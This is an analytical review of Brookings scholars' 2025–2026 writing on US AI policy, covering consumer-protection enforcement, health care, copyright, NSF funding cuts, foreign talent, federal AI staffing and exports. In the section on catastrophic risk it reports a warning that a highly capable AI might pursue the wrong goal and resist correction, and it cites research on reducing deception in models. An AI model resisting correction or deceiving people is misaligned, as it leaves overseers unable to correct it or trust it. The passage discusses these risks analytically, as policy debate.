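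Turner Lee described roles for three enforcers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders in 2023 that the complexity of an AI model did not excuse them from explaining why they refused someone credit. The FTC had acted against companies that made deceptive claims about AI, and a week before the hearing it had opened an inquiry into AI companions. More than 40 state attorneys general, from both parties, had warned AI companies that they would use existing law against chatbots that exploit children.

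Her best example was a $2.5 million settlement in Massachusetts, where the attorney general accused a student loan company of failing to reduce the harm that its automated underwriting could do to Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. Trump had told federal agencies to disregard this type of claim, which concerns a model's unequal effects, so the case shows what a state can do when the federal government doesn't act. She also described a Texas case as holding hospitals accountable, but the settlement was with the company that made the AI, as she and Stewart had correctly written in May.

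Turner Lee asked Congress for several things:

- laws on data privacy and consumer protection, including privacy safeguards for personal data used to train and run models;
- human oversight of automated decisions, with disclosure to the people affected and continuing audits of the underlying models;
- enough money and expert staff for the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau;
- room for states to go on legislating.

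She cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a model of what Congress could do. The bipartisan 2025 law requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request. It is a helpful precedent for addressing a narrow harm that nobody defends, but weaker evidence about the chances of a general privacy law, where companies have far more to lose.

She worried most about the regulators, because Congress had just cut the consumer bureau's funding and the administration was challenging the independence of agencies like the FTC. The FTC, at least, has since been more active than she feared. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October,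 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

The investigation counts against her roundtable prediction that the AI Action Plan would shrink the FTC's reach. It also supports her view that existing consumer law can apply to new AI, since the agency is relying on its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. But her concern was partly about who directs the agency, and an aggressive investigation doesn't show that the agency is independent. A case about safety incidents at two leading developers also does little for someone wrongly denied a loan because of a lender's model. Klein and Poirier's complaint that the administration had dismantled the consumer bureau is more relevant to that problem.

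### Health care, agile governance and copyright

The AI Action Plan calls for a "try-first" culture of AI adoption across American industry. In the Brookings roundtable on the plan, Ivan Lopez said he thought this was dangerous for patients. He cited a systematic review that found only 5 percent of language model studies used data from real patient care. He also doubted that the plan's proposed testing centers would solve the problem, because a model that does well on shared data can fail on one hospital's patients. He wanted studies of how systems perform in actual use, and help for poorer hospitals to run those studies.

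Niam Yaraghi was much more hopeful. He expected faster drug discovery and diagnosis from open models, access to government data and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try products under relaxed rules. But he thought the plan needed stronger signals on patient privacy and on making AI work with existing medical records, and that it failed to promote keeping clinicians involved in decisions.

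Lopez had the better evidence, although it does not quite support his conclusion that fast adoption "will cause more harm than good". The 5 percent figure describes published studies, and it shows how little researchers knew about these systems in clinics, not that the systems were hurting people. Since nobody knew whether they were, his demand for trials was reasonable. A sandbox could meet much of that demand if hospitals had to measure what happened to patients and publish the results, but neither man discussed that possibility.

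Landry Signé offered a more general remedy, which he called agile governance. He argued that law moves more slowly than technology and that agencies respond piecemeal, so governments should make policy with companies and civil society, test it on a small scale and revise it as they learn. He welcomed the plan's emphasis on the private sector but found too little in it about accountability, ethics and transparency. One of the tools he suggested, the sandbox, was already in the plan. His short comment left open the harder questions of what a company must do when an experiment goes badly and who can make it do so.

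Judy Wang and Turner Lee wrote that the plan's 28 pages did not mention whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, although technology companies had asked for clarity on this. At the launch, however, Trump said that paying for everything a model learns from was "not doable" and that China was not doing it. Wang and Turner Lee took this as an endorsement of training without payment and feared that it would hurt small creators most, because they cannot afford to sue large companies.

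Wang and Turner Lee read Trump's preference correctly, but their headline, that the plan "quietly guts copyright protections", is wrong. A presidential remark does not change copyright law, because Congress writes the statute and judges decide whether a particular use is fair. Wang and Turner Lee also suggested that the administration's silence could free companies from "litigation risk", but authors and publishers can sue without the administration's permission.

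### Present harms and catastrophic risk

When the center's scholars wrote about safety in 2025, they mostly meant harm that AI was already doing to identifiable people. Turner Lee told Congress about scammers who clone a relative's voice to rob the elderly, and about medical AI that may misdiagnose Black patients because its training data included too few of them. She also cited a child welfare tool that disproportionately flagged Black families for neglect investigations. Social workers disagreed with its risk ratings about a third of the time.

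She was doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. She noted that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expected it within a few years, but that many outside researchers did not. In one survey of AI researchers, more than three quarters thought current methods were unlikely to produce it. She advised against letting a hypothetical technology distract from present problems, but added that more autonomous systems could bring "greater and/or unique risks".

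*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, which Brookings published in July 2025, took the danger seriously. It warned that developers often fail to specify what they want, so a system can pursue the wrong goal, and that a system much more capable than people might resist correction. But it saw "plenty of time" to solve this, arguing that gains from training ever larger models had "hit a wall" and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of even an ordinary technician.

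These were defensible readings of the evidence in mid-2025, but they are now out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that the company's base models' errors in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had devised ways to reduce deception and other faults in small models, and that these methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

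*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that two leading models still could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Whether all this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and Turner Lee was right that companies do not share one. The answer matters to the July article's case for leaving catastrophic risk until later, which relied on there being plenty of time, but not to her case for protecting people from faulty credit and medical systems.

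By the summer of 2026, Brookings was publishing different kinds of proposals, including one from Beier and MacCarthy to require a federal license for every frontier model (the most advanced AI systems). Independent auditors would check each model against standards set by a neutral body such as NIST, and the audits would count as approved after a fixed period so that officials could not stall. Companies that seriously broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties. Beier and MacCarthy called exclusive self-regulation something between "naïveté and hubris". They also accused the administration of running a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system" through export controls, even though it had begun by repealing the Biden AI order as too burdensome.

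In September catastrophic risk became a regular subject at Brookings. Scholars from across the institution discussed it in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), and Darrell West discussed it with Wheeler and Bill Galston in a podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026). Another Brookings podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), covered an older worry, whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

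Wheeler had long opposed self-regulation. In the 2025 roundtable he wrote that companies "should not be allowed to write their own rulebook", and he argued the point again in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026). On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the findings. The accord states that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law.

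Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The promise of an outside auditor only partly addresses this objection. An auditor can report that a company's controls work as designed, but the accord lets the company design them, and no law punishes the company if they are too weak.

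## Research money, foreign talent, agency staff and exports

The AI Action Plan gave federal agencies a long list of work. The most frequent argument from the center's scholars in 2025 was that the administration was weakening the agencies and universities that would have to do it. In the Brookings roundtable, Darrell West called the plan's aims "noble objectives" and asked the administration to "reconcile what its right and left hands are doing".

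### The work the plan assigns

Much of the work falls to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university research in computing. Raj Korpan said in the roundtable that NSF is to lead new AI research labs, build places to test AI under realistic conditions, fund research on trustworthy and interpretable systems, and help train workers. It is also to expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power. The plan's text, in ETO's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also includes a proposal for a financial market for computing time, so that academics and start-ups can rent it without long contracts with the big cloud companies.

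NIST's main job is evaluation. The American Institute of Physics reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is to work with NSF and the Energy Department to develop the science of measuring AI models, and to publish guidance for agencies that want to run their own tests. Stephanie Pell pointed to the security work, which includes sharing threat information and checking the most advanced American models for national security risks.

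The administration had already sent Congress a budget request for 2026 that would have cut NSF from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion. AIP reported that the request added money for AI in many of NSF's research directorates, its main divisions, while cutting those directorates' overall budgets by 40 to 75 percent.

### Research money

A month before the plan came out, Turner Lee and Josie Stewart warned about cuts to research funding in Brookings' *Attacks on research and development could hamper technological innovation* (2025). The article attributes two effects to the administration's budget, a 31 percent overall reduction in computer science funding and a fall in the success rate of grant applications from 26 percent to 7 percent.

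Turner Lee repeated the 31 percent in her testimony and credited a New York Times analysis from May 2025. Asterisk's *The State of American Science Funding (For the Next Five Minutes)* says that analysis compared the grants NSF made between January 1 and May 21 with the average for the same months since 2015. So the figure almost certainly describes a slowdown that had already happened, not cuts "slated" for later. NSF could still have caught up by the end of the fiscal year in September, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants, put NSF's 2025 awards at about $17 per American after inflation, a level last seen in the 1990s, in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026).

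According to AIP's *The Week of June 2, 2025* (2025), the 7 percent figure was NSF's own forecast of what would happen if Congress passed the request, and NSF expected competitive awards to fall from around 9,600 to 2,300. Turner Lee and Stewart attributed the 7 percent figure to "some".

The administration answered that it was protecting AI. Its request said that AI and quantum research funding "is maintained at current levels" and that the cuts were for climate, clean energy, "woke" social science and other low priorities, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Turner Lee and Stewart acknowledged the exemption but replied that inflation would cancel out any small increase and that universities would lose much of the money they get for overhead. Turner Lee argued more persuasively in the testimony that the rest of the research system AI depends on was in danger. For example, a psychology grant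 may well fund research on why people trust a chatbot's bad advice.

The grant cancellations that Korpan put at more than 1,600 were real, but most were outside computing. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* lists only about 1,040 terminated grants. The totals may differ because they were counted at different times or because NSF had restored some grants. Science and math education accounts for 417 of the listed grants and more than half the money. The computing directorate lost 85 grants worth $45 million, about 7 percent of the total. The cancellations therefore support Turner Lee's concern about who gets to enter the field more than Korpan's concern about "foundational AI". But Turner Lee also told Congress that cuts at a federal health research agency would affect contracts to develop AI for medical imaging.

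Congress refused most of what the White House asked for:

| Fiscal year | White House request for NSF | House bill | Senate bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | 55% below 2026 | 20% below 2026 | Modest increase | Undecided in early December 2026 |

The 2026 law cut NSF's budget by 3.4 percent and included $30 million for NAIRR. Congress also instructed NSF not to cut any research directorate more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, called the outcome "a significant win" in its *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026).

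By the summer, NSF was trimming hundreds of basic science programs by 20 to 30 percent or more, according to Mervis in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. Unnamed sources suspected that the agency wanted the money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion initiative to turn discoveries into products. In August, Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* reported that NSF was withholding $1 billion for a White House project. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that the six traditional research directorates, including computing, had lost 16 percent since 2024, even though NSF's research account was the same size. All six were below the minimum Congress had set. The directorate for technology and partnerships, which helps move research into commercial use, had gained 46 percent.

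The forecasts based on the budget request were therefore wrong about the budget, but researchers still bore part of the proposed cut, because the executive branch decides how quickly NSF spends its money and on what. Korpan's charge that the administration had "destabilized" the agency has held up better than the 7 percent estimate. In April 2026 the administration removed the entire board that oversees NSF, according to van Deelen's *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*. By late November the agency's leadership was in doubt again, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

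House appropriators had told NSF to prioritize research on national security needs, including AI and quantum computing, and to expand partnerships with companies. Although there is a case for moving money toward applied work, companies already pay for research that leads to products and seldom pay for research with no product in view. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that cutting public money for the second kind would reduce total research instead of shifting the work to industry. Its example is the atomic clock, which came out of federally funded physics and later made GPS possible. West had made the same argument about the internet and wireless technology.

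Chinasa Okolo, who had recently finished a doctorate in computer science, was more concerned with training. She wanted new AI fellowships and more money for an NSF program that helps people in industry return to university for a doctorate. But by June 2026, NSF was increasingly returning applications for graduate fellowships without reviewing them, even when the proposed research qualified, van Deelen reported.

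The White House proposed cutting the computing directorate by 63 percent for 2027. According to AIP, NSF would make 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025, though the average grant would be 14 percent larger. Scientific American quoted the administration as saying its budget was a way "to achieve real savings". The Senate's draft bill would give NSF slightly more than it had in 2026, as McKenzie (2026) described in November in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Temporary funding runs out on December 11.

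### Foreign students and founders

In June 2024, as a candidate, Trump promised on a podcast that foreign graduates of American universities would automatically get a green card. Wang and Turner Lee (2025), in *Trump’s immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*, contrast that promise with what followed. In early April 2025, the government abruptly revoked the visas of about 1,800 students and exchange visitors at 280 colleges. It announced on April 25 that it would restore their status, but some had already left the country and could not return to finish their degrees.

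Wang and Turner Lee thought this had hit AI especially hard. They cited 21 lawsuits in which the student's major was known, nine of which involved students in computing or related fields, but that sample is small and self-selected. Their stronger evidence was that international students make up 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields. At that share, even a modest drop in foreign enrollment would leave university labs short of people.

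Turner Lee told Congress that 77 percent of the top American AI companies had at least one founder who was a first- or second-generation immigrant. Her testimony cites the July article, which credits the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that studies immigration. The figure includes founders born in the United States to immigrant parents, whom no student visa rule would have kept out. Her testimony also says that 42 percent of the companies had a founder who first came as an international student, which fits her argument better. Neither percentage measures how many of these companies would have existed without that founder.

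She also told Congress that the AI Action Plan failed to mention how the country would attract foreign talent or develop its own. Her criticism on foreign talent is fair, and Mark Muro called the same omission "a huge gap". But the plan does address domestic talent, and a few pages later her own testimony describes its proposals for apprenticeships and technical education.

The administration said its policy protected security and jobs. Secretary of State Rubio said the visa revocations targeted students whose activities "run counter" to national interests, and the State Department promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese nationals in "critical fields". In September 2025, two days after Turner Lee testified, Trump signed a proclamation charging employers $100,000 for each new worker they bring from abroad on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. He argued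 that companies had used the program to replace Americans with cheaper labor.

The security argument has some merit, because foreign governments can pressure their citizens abroad and AI research is worth stealing. But that is a reason to screen individuals, and the government reversed the April revocations within weeks, which suggests it did not have a good reason for every one. The jobs argument is more plausible for routine programming than for AI research, where most graduate students are foreign and Americans would need years to replace them.

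Some of the loss of foreign talent began before Trump's second term. Wang and Turner Lee noted that Canada drew nearly 40,000 foreign-born graduates of American universities between 2017 and 2021, and that per-country limits on green cards leave about 400,000 Indian applicants unlikely to get one in their lifetimes. Congress could have changed those limits under any recent president.

### Experts in government

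The AI Action Plan called for recruiting leading AI researchers into federal agencies. Pell doubted that good researchers would join after the administration's efforts to "purge federal workers at scale", or that agencies could keep enough of their existing staff.

Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* explains why AI staff were so vulnerable to dismissal. About a quarter of the government's job listings for AI specialists dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired were still on probation, which made them much easier to dismiss, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, was starting work in February 2025. Firings and resignations later shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000. The government also closed 18F, a small office that built digital services for other agencies.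 This evidence suggests that the cuts fell heavily on the newest AI specialists, though it doesn't show how many left.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, agreed that agencies lacked AI talent but blamed other causes. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) cites slow hiring, uncompetitive pay, and jobs that carry little prestige and involve "DEI-infused processes". It recommends that Congress authorize a US Tech Force, with a reserve of experts who could serve without giving up private careers. Slow hiring and low pay are real obstacles that predate 2025. They also make the dismissals look worse, since the government had hired these people through that slow process and then made them the easiest to fire.

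The AI Safety Institute fared better than its association with Biden might have suggested. At Trump's direction, the administration renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name, and the AI Action Plan then gave it a central role in testing models. According to AIP, science adviser Michael Kratsios said how to measure and evaluate models is "still an open scientific question", which is a good reason to keep such a body. A White House plan is not a law, so it could not satisfy R Street's objection that Congress should authorize the institute.

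Pell's worst case, agencies too depleted to act, has not happened. By August 2026 they had responded to the plan with model evaluations, new standards, grant programs and many requests for information, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). These responses show that agencies were active but give little indication of the quality of their work. Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, warned that the push for faster adoption could produce uneven results across agencies. Pell's doubt looks most justified at NSF. Congress rejected the proposed cut to NSF's research budget but accepted in full the proposed cut to its operating account, which fell by 21 percent to $355 million.

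The OMB memos of April 2025 kept the post of chief AI officer, so researchers can follow the careers of at least one group of federal AI leaders. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, looked at 27 people who had left the post and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This bears only indirectly on Pell's question, since the careers of people who left don't show whether their agencies found good replacements. It may matter for recruitment, though, because if the post seldom leads to a new career, agencies will have to attract people with the work itself.

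### Competition, exports and regional economies

Tom Wheeler agreed with the plan's opening claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. But he argued in the roundtable that the administration would not get that ecosystem without a domestic competition policy. In his view, a few dominant companies, free of oversight, would discourage new rivals and slow new applications, and foreign companies would then take market share.

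The plan's proposed market for computing time and its support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would make it cheaper to start an AI company. But they would not stop a large cloud company from favoring its own AI products over a customer's, which is the kind of problem a competition policy would address. Wheeler's short comment did not say what such a policy should contain. His prediction has not come true at the top of the market, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept releasing stronger models in quick succession. Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger than Google, but both have depended on investment and computing power from the technology giants, so their success is only partial evidence against him.

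Cameron Kerry wrote about the order promoting AI exports in "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies sells chips, data systems, models and applications together. He thought America had a lot to sell and that its allies had good reason to distrust Chinese systems shaped by Communist Party doctrine. Leading advocates of "sovereign AI", in which countries use AI while keeping control over it, accept that they cannot do without American technology altogether, but they want to choose where to depend on it. Kerry argued that an "all-or-nothing sales pitch" makes that choice harder and feeds their fear of dependence.

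Kerry's argument is persuasive for the two cases he considered, Europe and India, which have large markets and technology industries of their own. A smaller country with few engineers might be glad to buy a complete system that works. The order also determines only which packages get the government's help, and a company can still sell its chips or its model separately. But Kerry's point is about the message the order sends, and he was probably right that an offer to supply every layer will not reassure a government that already worries about relying on the United States.

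Muro judged the plan against Brookings' work on how ready American cities are for AI, which looks at talent, innovation infrastructure and business adoption. He liked the plan's support for research, skills and computing access. He objected that its sections on science never mention universities, that it treats environmental rules as mere obstacles, and that it has nothing on building up regional clusters of AI companies. He concluded that it could be "moderately helpful" to regions if the government funded it and implemented it thoughtfully. The $30 million for NAIRR is small for a national program, at about a third of one percent of NSF's 2026 budget.

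### The effect on American competitiveness so far

In June 2025, Turner Lee and Stewart warned that technology companies "stand to lose the most" from the cuts and urged them to speak up for universities. Some of those companies are Brookings donors. Eighteen months later, there is no sign of that loss in the leading products. The strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese open models are some months behind.

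But those models are a poor test of the warning. Private companies built them with their own money, and most of the people who did the work had trained years before the cuts. A doctorate in computing usually takes five years or more, so a student who decided against an American university in the fall of 2025 would not have joined a company's research staff until about 2030. The same delay means the scholars' prediction cannot yet be refuted, which is a reason to hold it less confidently than they did.

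Research spending gives an earlier indication. According to CSIS, China recently passed the United States in total spending on research and development, and the U.S. lead in basic research is shrinking. China's rise began long before 2025, so the Trump administration did not cause it. But the cuts at NSF make it easier for China to close the gap in basic research, where companies are least likely to replace the lost funding.
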